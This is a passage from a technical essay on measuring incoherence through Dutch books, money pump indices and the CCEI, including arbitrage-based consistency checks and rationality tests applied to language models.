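| Misses at levels of 5% and 5% | 0.741 | 0.009 | 0.750 |
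| False alarms at levels of 7% and 2% | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Misses at levels of 7% and 2% | 0.683 | 0.026 | 0.709 |

A scientist who always tests at the 5 percent level should expect 0.10 false alarms instead of 0.09 if the null hypothesis is true, and 0.750 misses instead of 0.709 if it is false. The fixed level is worse in both cases, so an adversary who offered to swap the tests one study at a time would be certain to leave the scientist with more expected errors.

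We can also work out the credence that each choice implies. If both errors are equally costly, the 5 percent level minimizes the expected cost only for someone whose odds on the null hypothesis are

$$e^{\,1.645\,d - d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{5},$$

where $n$ is the number of measurements. This gives a credence in the null hypothesis of 0.759 for 25 measurements, 0.784 for 100 and 0.195 for 400. A scientist who uses the 5 percent level for 25 and 100 measurements is therefore only slightly incoherent, because an adversary who buys at one price and sells at the other makes less than 0.03 per unit of stake. With 25 and 400 measurements the same adversary makes 0.56.

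Malinsky doubts that the Dutch book gives scientists a reason to change their methods. In the general proof, the adversary can multiply each bet by any number, but a scientist gains nothing by repeating a test on the same data and cannot run it 2.7 times. He argues that the comparison of total errors is more persuasive because it needs no bets or prior credences, only the rule that a test with fewer errors of both kinds is better. Classical statisticians already accept this rule for single studies, and the comparison applies it to several studies together. Under a coherent rule, the significance level falls as the sample grows. Particle physicists have a stricter convention, a level of about 3 in 10 million for claiming a discovery, but Malinsky points out that it is also incoherent if they use it for every sample size.

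### Should only the worst Dutch book count?

The philosopher Julia Staffel compared these measures to find one that captures how incoherent an agent's credences are overall. In one of her examples, an agent has a credence of 0.5 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. If it bets on both with a stake of 1 each, it pays 1.1 and gets 1 back whichever is true. Dividing the sure loss of 0.1 by the sum of the stakes gives a score of 0.05, and dividing it by the largest stake gives 0.1.

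So far the two measures differ only by a factor of two. But suppose another agent has a credence of 0.6 in p, 0.5 in not-p and 0.9 in a tautology, a claim true in every possible situation. An adversary can make two Dutch books against this agent.

| Bets | Sure loss | Sum of stakes | Loss by sum of stakes | Loss by largest stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and not-p | 0.1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Tautology | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
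| All three | 0.2 | 3 | 0.067 | 0.2 |

If the sure loss is divided by the sum of the stakes, the adversary does best to bet only on the tautology, paying 0.9 for a bet that is certain to pay 1. Adding the other two bets would lower the ratio from 0.1 to 0.067. The agent therefore scores 0.1, and would still score 0.1 if it corrected its credences in p and not-p. Staffel calls this *swamping*, because only the worst Dutch book affects the score.

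Swamping happens because combining two Dutch books adds both their losses and their stakes, so the combined ratio of loss to stakes always lies between the original two. The rates of loss and profit have the same problem, because escrow also adds up across bets. Swamping can produce rankings that are hard to accept. On the sum-of-stakes measure, an agent whose only fault is a credence of 0.89 in one tautology scores 0.11, while an agent with credence 0.6 in each of a thousand unrelated claims and in each of their negations scores 0.1.

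Staffel therefore prefers to divide by the largest stake. The adversary can then place a bet of up to 1 on every claim, and making one Dutch book does not reduce the profit from another. The agent with three credences scores 0.2, which falls to 0.1 if it corrects its credences in p and not-p. The agent with a thousand incoherent pairs scores 200.

The largest-stake rate can grow with the number of credences we ask about, even if the agent is no more careless about any of them. It also counts the same mistake again if we reword the question and the agent repeats its answers. Ten wordings of the claim with credences of 0.5 and 0.6 would raise the largest-stake rate from 0.1 to 1, while the sum-of-stakes rate would stay at 0.05. We should therefore use the largest-stake rate to compare agents only when they have answered the same questions.

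An agent may also have a low credence in a tautology because it has not worked out that the claim is true. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes using rates of incoherence as a guide for this kind of uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

### Sure loss as a distance from coherence

Incoherence can also be measured by how much an agent would have to change its credences to make them coherent. The largest-stake rate equals the smallest *total* change that makes the credences coherent, and the sum-of-stakes rate equals the smallest possible value of the *largest* change. Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger published this result in 2015. It is the counterpart for credences of the theorem that an adversary's profit from a money pump equals the money the agent wasted.

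To prove it, suppose that the agent has credences $c_1, \dots, c_n$ in $n$ claims. Let $v_i(w)$ be 1 if claim $i$ is true in the possible situation $w$ and 0 if it is false. If we scale the bets so that the largest stake is 1, the largest-stake rate is

$$\max_{|\alpha_i| \le 1} \; \min_{w} \; \sum_{i} \alpha_i \big(c_i - v_i(w)\big).$$

The adversary chooses the stakes and then faces the situation in which it gains least. Nothing changes if it faces the least favourable probability distribution over situations instead, because an average is never below its lowest term. Under such a distribution, the average of $v_i(w)$ is the probability $p_i$ of claim $i$, and the sets of probabilities that arise in this way are exactly the coherent credences. The rate is therefore

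$$\max_{|\alpha_i| \le 1} \; \min_{p \text{ coherent}} \; \sum_{i} \alpha_i\,(c_i - p_i).$$

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, allows us to swap the maximum and the minimum here. After the swap, the adversary knows $p$ when it chooses its stakes. It sets $\alpha_i$ to 1 if $c_i$ is above $p_i$ and to $-1$ if $c_i$ is below, which earns it the full difference on every claim:

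$$\text{largest-stake rate} = \min_{p \text{ coherent}} \; \sum_i |c_i - p_i|.$$

For the other measure, the stakes must add up to 1 at most. An adversary who knows $p$ then puts everything on the claim with the largest difference, so

$$\text{sum-of-stakes rate} = \min_{p \text{ coherent}} \; \max_i |c_i - p_i|.$$

Mathematicians call the total change the Manhattan distance and the largest change the Chebyshev distance. For credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation, lowering both by 0.05 makes the largest change as small as possible. The total change is 0.1, and dividing it differently between the two can't reduce it. The Chebyshev distance is subject to swamping. The agent with credences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 has to raise the last one by 0.1 in any case, so smaller corrections to the other two don't affect the distance.

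The result also lets us compute both rates by using linear programming to find the nearest coherent credences, with one variable for the probability of each possible situation. This works well for a few claims, but $k$ independent yes-or-no facts give $2^k$ situations. There is probably no method that is fast in every case, because checking coherence is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT. If an agent has a credence of 1 in every clause of a 3-SAT problem, its credences are coherent exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies all the clauses.

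De Bona's *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* gives an example in which three doctors estimate how often patients with a certain disease have two symptoms. One says that at least 60 percent have both symptoms, another that at least 50 percent have the first but not the second, and a third that at most 80 percent have the first. The first two estimates imply that at least 110 percent have the first symptom, which is 30 percentage points above the third doctor's limit. Making the estimates consistent therefore requires a total change of at least 30 points, and changing all three equally keeps the largest change to 10 points.

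The third doctor needs to meet with the first two, even though the first two estimates contradict each other and neither contradicts the third on its own. If the first two doctors both settle on 50 percent, they imply that every patient has the first symptom, which contradicts the third estimate. De Bona proves that no measure can be zero only for coherent estimates, never jump when an estimate changes slightly, and also ignore any estimate that belongs to no smallest contradictory set. Here the only such set contains the first two estimates, yet leaving out the third lowers the total change from 0.3 to 0.1. De Bona keeps the first two properties and weakens the last, so that a measure may count estimates like the third doctor's.

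Chen, Lanier and Quah proved that no index for purchases can have even the first two properties. For credences, the two distances have both, because any limit of coherent credences is also coherent. Researchers can therefore detect every violation in credences with a continuous measure.

### Adding credences without adding to the loss

An incoherent agent can form opinions about new questions without becoming more exploitable. Schervish and colleagues showed this for exploitability measured by the adversary's rate of profit. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 in three events, exactly one of which will happen. These sum to only 0.8, so an adversary can buy a bet that pays 1 on each event for 0.8 in total and make a sure profit of 25 percent. If the agent then sets a credence in the second event conditional on the first not happening, any value from 0.375 to 0.625 leaves the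 rate of profit at 25 percent. The usual formula for conditional probability gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, which is within this range. Schervish and colleagues prove that using this formula never raises the rate of profit when the credences sum to less than 1.

*Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) extends the idea to an agent's plans for revising its credences. The standard rule, conditionalization, says that after learning B, an agent's credence in A should equal its earlier credence in A given B. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 in B and 0.4 in A and B together, but plans to have a credence of 0.4 in A if it learns B, instead of the 0.5 that the rule requires. The adversary sells it a bet that pays 1 if A and B are both true, for 0.40, and a bet that pays 0.40 if B is false, for 0.08. If B is false, the agent gets back 0.40 of the 0.48 it paid, and loses 0.08.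 If it learns B, the adversary buys from it, for 0.40, a bet that pays 1 if A is true. This cancels the first bet, and the agent again loses 0.08, the price of the second.

They include such plans in the largest-stake measure by treating them as conditional credences. For a plan to have a credence of $q$ in A after learning B, the contribution to the total is

$$\big|\,p(A \text{ and } B) - q\,p(B)\,\big|,$$

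where $p$ is the coherent probability function that makes the whole total as small as possible. In the example this is $|0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.8| = 0.08$, the same as the sure loss.

We can now separate the loss that an already incoherent agent's plans add from the loss it faces anyway. De Bona and Staffel describe Jane and Clara, who both have credences of 0.4 in A and B together, 0.4 in B without A, 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. The first two should add up to the third but fall 0.1 short, so both people face a sure loss of 0.1. If they learn B, Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 in A and Clara plans to have 0.3. Jane's plan adds nothing to the loss, but Clara's raises it to 0.23. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 would add nothing.

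De Bona and Staffel use these results to explain why coherence is worth approximating. Credences nearer to coherence expose an agent to smaller losses. Other philosophers object that credences with a larger possible sure loss sometimes guide action better. De Bona and Staffel don't claim that an agent should always choose the plan that adds least to the loss. An agent that knows which of its credences came from a mistake should correct that one, even if another change would be smaller.

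### Arbitrage against language-model forecasters

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a sure loss to evaluate forecasts whose outcomes aren't known yet. It treats a model's forecasts as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, a trading program that raises its price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. Each further purchase costs more than the last, so an adversary can't double its profit by doubling its bets. This solves the problem of scale without dividing the loss by anything.

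A trader who moves the price of a bet from $f$ to $p$ earns $\log(p/f)$ if the event happens and $\log\big((1-p)/(1-f)\big)$ if it does not. The *arbitrage metric* is the largest total profit that an adversary can guarantee by moving the prices of logically related questions:

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_{i \text{ true in } \omega}\log\frac{p_i}{f_i} \;+ \sum_{i \text{ false in } \omega}\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-f_i},$$

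where $\omega$ ranges over the combinations of outcomes that are logically possible. A conditional question adds nothing if its condition turns out to be false.

For a claim and its negation, with forecasts $f$ and $g$, we can solve this by hand. The adversary moves the prices to $p$ and $1-p$. If the claim is true it earns $2\log p - \log\big(f(1-g)\big)$, and if the claim is false it earns $2\log(1-p) - \log\big((1-f)g\big)$. The guaranteed profit is highest when the two are equal, which gives

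$$-2\log\Big(\sqrt{f(1-g)} + \sqrt{(1-f)\,g}\Big).$$

With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the adversary makes a profit of about 0.01 and moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51, the profit is only 0.0001. Reducing the error tenfold therefore reduces the profit a hundredfold, whereas the largest-stake rate would fall only from 0.1 to 0.01. The metric thus gives little weight to small inconsistencies, which are unavoidable when a model gives slightly different answers each time it runs.

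The metric is stricter about probabilities near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, but the first pair yields a larger profit, 0.057. Paleka and colleagues consider this an advantage over earlier metrics, which scored the two pairs the same. The minimax argument also shows, at least for questions without conditions, that the metric equals the smallest total Kullback-Leibler divergence between coherent probabilities and the forecasts. This divergence measures how much probabilities differ and gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

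They tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024 with ten kinds of check. One checks that a claim and its paraphrase get the same probability, and another that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both. For most models they used 5,000 sets of related questions, based on prediction markets and news articles. They counted a check as failed if the metric was at least 0.01, which is its value when a forecaster gives a claim probability 0.5 and its paraphrase 0.6. On the market questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58 percent of the negation checks and 56 percent of the paraphrase checks. It did better on the checks where one claim implied another, failing 27 percent.

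They also compared consistency with accuracy, which they measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Lower is better on both measures. Over all ten checks combined, the correlation between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score was 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Among single checks, the highest correlation on the market questions was 0.92, for the check on conditional probabilities described above. On the news questions, the highest was 0.75, for a version of that check with three claims instead of two. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

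This is modest evidence that an adversary's profit predicts accuracy, because there were few forecasters and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test that doesn't measure consistency, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, not far below those of the combined arbitrage metric. A second metric in the same paper had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. It measures how many standard deviations the forecasts are from those of a forecaster who counts outcomes in random simulations.

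If inconsistency caused the inaccuracy, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, which queries GPT-4o-mini on several related questions and replaces its answers with the prices that would remain after the adversary's trades. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the system used, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Forecasts can also remain inconsistent on a check that the system used. If a model gives 0.5 to a claim, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the system changes the first two forecasts to about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ.

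Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency more than the reverse. Andrews cites experiments from 2025 in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, even though the training did not reward consistency. This fits the idea that a model gives more consistent answers as a by-product of understanding the world better.

More recent work looks for Dutch books across a whole set of forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) does this for stock market forecasts, using a measure that is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all of them. Checking only small groups of forecasts can miss a Dutch book that involves more of them. If a model gives 0.4 to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes, any two of the forecasts are compatible, but all three sum to 1.2. Similarly, every pair of purchases can satisfy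 WARP while a longer cycle violates GARP.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses narrow tests to identify the kind of mistake a model makes. One test asks about the same event under different descriptions. If the model's probabilities differ, it may be attaching them to the wording instead of the event, and an adversary can gain the difference by buying a bet on the event from the model at the lower price and selling it back at the higher one. Another test uses six nested events, each including the one before, so the probabilities should never fall from one event to the next. The third test checks whether the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1.

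*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models to avoid Dutch books with bounded stakes. Such training doesn't require known outcomes, but for the same reason it doesn't reward accuracy. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a model that answers 50 percent to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly.

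## Judging whether a measured value is large

A CCEI of 0.93 or a money pump index of 6 percent is hard to interpret on its own. Economists often call an agent approximately coherent if its CCEI is above 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, but none of these cut-offs comes from theory. According to Echenique's *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Varian proposed 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", because researchers knew the number from tests of statistical significance. The cut-off of 0.90 has a slightly better basis. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, trace it to the 2007 experiment of Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv. Most records of random choices in that experiment scored below 0.90, but random choices would score differently on other budgets.

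We can judge whether a value is large without a fixed threshold by asking whether errors in the data could have produced it, how an agent choosing at random would have scored, how low a score the budgets allowed, and whether the agent would get the same score again.

### Errors in the recorded prices

The supermarket study by Echenique and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to answer the question about errors. It used checkout records from four stores in a Midwestern American city, covering 494 households from June 1991 to June 1993. Among the 396 households (80 percent) whose four-week totals violated GARP, the money pump index averaged about 6 percent, or $12.80 of the average monthly food bill of $213.

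That 6 percent applies only to the purchases involved in a violation, and the median number of contradictory pairs was only 2 out of a possible 325. An adversary who exploited two separate pairs would take 6 percent of four months' spending, or about 1 percent of what the household spent in two years. The violations also look milder when measured by the CCEI, because the contradictory pairs needed an average slack of only 2.6 percent. Most readers who use the 0.95 cut-off would overlook them.

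Echenique and colleagues then tested whether errors in the prices alone could account for the violations. Suppose that each recorded price $p$ is the true price $q$ plus a random error $\varepsilon$, which is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The money an adversary could extract from two contradictory purchases then has two parts:

$$(p_1-p_2)\cdot(x_1-x_2) = (q_1-q_2)\cdot(x_1-x_2) + (\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)\cdot(x_1-x_2).$$

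If the household was coherent at the true prices, and an extra dollar was worth the same to it both times, Afriat's inequalities imply that the first part is zero or negative. The recorded money pump is therefore no larger than the second part, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$. We can reject coherence at the 5 percent level if the money pump is more than 1.645 times this standard deviation.

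The first two purchases of the running example have a money pump of 2, and the bundles differ by one unit of each good. The critical value is $3.29\,\sigma$, so we can reject coherence only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.61. Even a $\sigma$ of 0.61 would be a large error when the prices are 1 and 2.

In the supermarket data, the main source of error was coupons. Echenique and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the standard deviation of the coupon discounts, 1.11 cents per unit, and found no violation large enough to reject coherence. When they reduced $\sigma$ to a fifth of this value, the test rejected coherence for about 5 percent of the violations. Even this isn't much evidence of incoherence, because a test at the 5 percent level can reject that many by chance.

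The test is biased towards not rejecting. It sets the first part of the money pump to zero, as if the household were only just coherent. For most coherent households this part is negative, because they buy less of a good when it becomes more expensive. The test therefore rejects coherent households less than 5 percent of the time, but it also misses some incoherent ones. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge this and still find the result convincing, because the assumed error had to be much smaller before the test rejected any household. Cherchye and colleagues point out that the test also uses the same $\sigma$ for every good, so the result depends on whether we measure the price of eggs by the egg or by the dozen.

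The test's assumption that the worth of money stays the same between purchases can cause the opposite mistake. In the earlier example of three purchases with a perfect CCEI and a money pump index of 83 percent, if two of the recorded prices were too low by just 0.0001, the choices were coherent at the true prices. The test would still reject coherence for any $\sigma$ below about 0.43, because the coherent explanation requires the worth of money to change enormously between purchases.

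### Comparison with random choice

In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed a way to measure how demanding a test of GARP is. We take the budgets an agent faced and simulate many shoppers who divide each budget at random. The *power* of the test is the share of simulated records that violate GARP. If the power is high, a record without violations is good evidence of coherence. We can also calculate the CCEI or money pump index of each simulated record and see where the real agent's value falls among them.

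On the supermarket budgets, three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP, compared with 396 real ones. Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford proposed a measure called *predictive success*, which is the share of real agents that pass minus the share of agents choosing at random that pass. Here it is about 20 percent minus 99 percent, or −0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. Taken literally, this means that more households would have satisfied GARP if they had filled their baskets at random.

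A better explanation is that the simulated shoppers were unrealistic. They spread their money over every brand in the data, while a real household buys only some brands in any month. Crawford and Tian showed that random spending on so many goods rarely violates GARP. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random choice is a poor model of incoherence. They would prefer to compare shoppers with a clearly irrational model of behaviour, but there are many such models and no obvious one to choose.

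Cherchye and colleagues use the agent's own purchases instead of inventing a random shopper. They keep the budgets in place and shuffle the proportions in which the agent bought the goods. If the agent chose its proportions without regard to prices, every order was equally likely, and the real order should have a typical CCEI. The test rejects random choice at the 5 percent level if no more than 5 percent of all orders score at least as high as the real one. Each agent therefore gets its own cut-off, which is valid for a record of any length. The same method works with the other indices.

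We can carry out the test by hand on the running example. The agent bought the two goods in proportions of 1:2, then 2:1, then 1:1. The second and third purchases had the same prices, so the six possible orders give only three different results.

| Proportions at prices (1, 2) | Proportions at prices (2, 1) | CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| 1:2 (the real record) | 2:1 and 1:1 | 0.8 |
| 2:1 | 1:2 and 1:1 | 1 |
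| 1:1 | 1:2 and 2:1 | 1 |

No order scores lower than the agent's own, so there is no evidence that the agent did better than chance. Three purchases are too few for this test, because one of the six possible orders is already 17 percent of the total. With four purchases there are 24 orders, and a record that scores higher than all the others can just reach the 5 percent level. With 26 purchases there are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ orders, so we would shuffle the record a few thousand times instead of scoring every order.

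Unless the data show otherwise, Echenique and colleagues assume that a household is coherent, while Cherchye and colleagues assume that it chooses at random. A household with a short record could easily pass the first test and fail the second, because a short record provides little evidence against either assumption.

Failing the second test doesn't show that an agent is incoherent. Someone who always buys equal numbers of left and right shoes is coherent, but shuffling the proportions changes nothing, so the test cannot distinguish this person from a random shopper. Passing is also easy when the record is long, and an agent that does clearly better than chance can still lose a considerable amount to an adversary.

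### How the budgets limit the score

Some budgets make a low score impossible. When one budget contains another, as mentioned earlier, the two cannot reveal a violation at all. Other budgets restrict the score less completely. When there are two goods, let $R$ be the largest factor by which their relative price differs between any two observations. Then for every agent

$$\text{CCEI} \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{R}}.$$

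To see why, take two contradictory purchases and scale both budgets to 1. Suppose the price of one good is multiplied by $r$ between the first and second observations, and the price of the other by a larger number $s$. The first bundle costs at least $r$ at the second prices, and the second bundle costs at least $1/s$ at the first prices. The product of these costs is therefore at least $r/s$, which is no smaller than $1/R$. The larger of the two costs, which is the CCEI of the pair, is then at least $1/\sqrt{R}$. With two goods, longer cycles cannot produce a lower value.

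No agent can score below 0.5 if the relative price varies by a factor of 4, as in the running example, or below 0.953 if it varies by only 10 percent. In the second case, even an agent that spent its whole budget on whichever good had become relatively more expensive would pass Varian's cut-off of 0.95.

The score also depends on which choices the agent makes at which prices. Echenique describes an agent that switches between two sets of tastes, spending 90 percent of its budget on the first good under one set and 90 percent on the second good under the other. The first row of the following table uses his prices, and the other two rows show the same agent's score at different prices. The budget is always 1.

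| Prices when it favours good 2 | Prices when it favours good 1 | CCEI | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.80 | 30% |
| (1/10, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.95 | 33.5% |
| (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 1) | 1 | 0% |

The agent's tastes are equally unstable in all three rows. In the second row, it looks more coherent by the CCEI and less coherent by the money pump index. In the third row, it gets a perfect score because, under each set of tastes, it faces prices at which it can't afford the other bundle.

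Comparing each score with random choice does not fully correct for differences between budgets. According to Echenique's note, random choice can give the same results on two sets of budgets while an agent with unstable tastes scores differently on them. Comparing agents that faced identical budgets is therefore safest.

### Measuring the same person twice

If the CCEI measures a lasting trait, people should get similar scores when they repeat the test. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, checked this with data on more than 1,600 people. In their own online experiments, participants divided hypothetical budgets between themselves and their best friend. They saw the same kind of choice in three formats: a diagram, a list of bundles and a slider.

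Nitsch and colleagues measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By the standard they used, reliability is poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, and good above 0.75.

| Comparison | CCEI | Houtman-Maks index |
|---|---|---|
| Same format, same session (148 people) | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
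| Different formats, same session (148 people) | 0.37 to 0.41 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| Diagram format, five months apart (97 people) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Earlier published experiments | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.69 |

None of these values is good. With a reliability of 0.5, someone who scores 0.10 below average on one test can be expected to score only 0.05 below average on the next. The low values between formats are a particular problem because researchers use these formats interchangeably.

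Careless mistakes could make the scores unreliable, so Nitsch and colleagues let participants revise some of their choices. The revisions made the choices slightly less coherent on average, and the scores did not become more reliable. A more likely cause is that people differ little in coherence. Most participants were highly coherent. Repeated scores from the same person were fairly close together, at least in experiments with 20 or more choices, but not close enough to distinguish between people whose scores were all similar. The group's average predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as that person's previous score did.

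The indices are therefore better suited to describing groups than to ranking individuals. A study that looks for links between coherence and wealth, for example, needs a large sample to make up for the noise. More choices per person might help, but they could also tire participants. In the second study, the number who reported being very tired rose from 10 after the first round to 29 after the next. Nitsch and colleagues suggest making the choices harder or adding time pressure, so that people differ more.

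Aguiar and Kashaev cite these findings as a reason not to train AI models to raise their CCEI, as Andrews has proposed. This objection is weaker for models than for people, because an experimenter can ask a model thousands of questions without tiring it and can start each repetition in a new conversation, so that it has no memory of the last one.

### Scores of language models

In 2023 Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budgets to allocate in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. Zhong's university, HKUST (2025), puts the number of tasks at 10,000. Andrews reports that the average CCEI was above 0.997 in every area, higher than the average for people in similar experiments. He also notes that the tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets.

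Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four models from 2024 and early 2025. In the risk task, a model divides 100 points between two accounts, only one of which will pay out. In the social task, it divides them between itself and another agent. Each model had 100 conversations, each covering 25 budgets. The researchers then changed the format by putting all 25 questions in one prompt or by offering 21 fixed answers to each question.

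| Model | Task | One question at a time | All in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| | Social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| | Social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| | Social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

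In comparable experiments, people average between 0.881 and 0.980 on risk and between 0.860 and 0.967 on social choices. All four models scored significantly higher than simulated random choosers when they answered one question at a time. The two larger models scored close to 1 in every format, but the scores of the two smaller ones depended heavily on the format. Qwen would look more coherent than most people in one format and badly incoherent in another, even with the same kind of budgets.

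A model can get a perfect score on these tasks without weighing anything up. If it always splits its 100 points equally, its choices fit an ordinary utility function and its CCEI is 1, even if it ignores the exchange rates. A comparison with random choice would not reveal this, because equal splits really are coherent. This could plausibly happen, since in a second set of tasks GPT-4o gave away exactly half of its money every time it could share with another player, and DeepSeek-V3 opened exactly half of the boxes every time in a game about risk. We therefore need to look at the choices themselves before taking a score near 1 as a sign of careful decision-making.

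Harder budgets might also distinguish the models better. People averaged only 0.870 in the experiment Aguiar and Kashaev analysed, which used 50 budgets and three goods. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study testing whether a language model's choices under uncertainty fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function.

Studies disagree on whether assigning a model a role affects its CCEI. Wang and colleagues told the models to answer as people of various ages, genders, ethnicities, education levels and occupations, and found no significant effect. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a large drop, with OpenAI's o1-mini averaging 0.298 in the role of an economist and 0.127 in the role of a biotechnology expert. Andrews cites this as evidence that expert roles make models less coherent.

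Wen's numbers are inconsistent, however. The results table lists 88 GARP violations for 100 biotechnology agents, so at least 12 agents had no violation and a CCEI of 1. Those 12 bring the average to 0.12, so the other 88 would have to average less than 0.01 to produce the reported average of 0.127. By the limit derived above, scores that low are possible with two goods only if relative prices differ by a factor of more than 10,000. The table also lists an average of 0.873 for GPT in the 2023 study, with only 3 violations in 100 simulations, but 97 perfect scores would make the average at least 0.97. These results are not good evidence that expert roles have any effect.

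In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and levels of risk. They read the internal scores that determine how likely each answer is from the models with public weights, and estimated these scores from repeated answers for the others. The models ranked the investments with almost perfect consistency and rejected options that were clearly worse. But how much a model valued an option could change when the option was moved to another position in the list, or when a third option was added that was clearly worse than one of the other two.

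These changes affected the final choice only when a model was nearly indifferent between two options. An adversary who controlled the order of the options might be able to exploit this, but would probably gain little on each trade. A CCEI from a single fixed prompt would not reveal the problem. Andrews suggests describing the same budget in several ways and counting any contradictions between the answers as violations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. A score for one model in one format is therefore weak evidence about how the same model would choose in other settings.

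### What to report with an index

- **Several indices.** Report whether the data satisfy GARP, the CCEI and at least one measure of the money at stake. Echenique recommends using several because they can disagree. For an average money pump index, include the number of violations and the length of the cycles.
- **The budgets.** Give the number of observations and goods, the range of relative prices and, for two goods, the lowest CCEI that the budgets allow.
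- **A random benchmark.** Report how random choosers score on the same budgets and how they were simulated, or use the agent's own shuffled purchases.
- **Errors in the data.** Estimate how large the errors in prices or quantities are and whether a coherent agent with such errors could have produced the same value.
- **Repeat measurements.** Measure at least some agents twice, preferably in different formats, before ranking individuals.
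- **The prompt and settings.** For a language model, give the exact version, the full prompt, the answer format and the share of invalid answers. State whether the model could see its earlier choices, and repeat the test in new conversations with different wordings and option orders.
- **How the prices were set.** Andrews proves that if prices are drawn independently from a continuous range, a CCEI of 1 guarantees GARP with probability 1. This requires the agent to spend its whole budget and to base each choice only on the current prices and budget, which may not be true of a model that can see earlier rounds.

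## Whether extractable loss tracks incoherence

To find out whether exploitable loss is a good measure of incoherence, we need a way to compare how incoherent agents are without referring to loss. We could compare how unstable their preferences are, or how good their beliefs and decisions are. We can also look for agents that an adversary cannot exploit at all, even though no single utility function fits them.

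### Agents with two selves

In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique considers an agent whose incoherence comes from unstable preferences. The agent has two selves, Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, who take turns shopping. Each self is coherent and always spends a fixed share of the budget on each good. The agent violates GARP only because its selves have different preferences, so it should count as more incoherent the further apart those preferences are.

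The first example has four goods and two purchases. Hyde shops first and spends a share of 1/2 − θ on good 1 and 1/2 + θ on good 2. Jekyll shops second and spends the same shares on goods 3 and 4. (Echenique also gives each self a tiny amount of the other two goods, which we can ignore.) Between the two purchases, good 1 falls to a third of its price and good 2 to half, while good 3 triples in price and good 4 doubles. Each self therefore buys its goods when they are expensive. If both budgets are 1, each bundle would have cost

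$$\frac{1}{3}\Big(\frac12-\theta\Big)+\frac12\Big(\frac12+\theta\Big)=\frac{5}{12}+\frac{\theta}{6}$$

at the other set of prices. This is the agent's CCEI, and an adversary who swaps the bundles gains the rest of each budget. Echenique measures how far apart the selves are by the Euclidean distance between their spending shares, which is $\sqrt{1+4\theta^2}$.

| θ | Spending shares of each self | Distance between selves | CCEI | Money pump index |
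|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0.417 | 58.3% |
| 0.2 | 30% and 70% | 1.08 | 0.450 | 55.0% |
| 0.4 | 10% and 90% | 1.28 | 0.483 | 51.7% |

As the selves grow further apart, both indices improve. Varian's index and the minimum cost index also improve, because they depend on the same savings. The Houtman-Maks index stays at 1/2. The objection therefore applies to every measure that values the contradiction in money.

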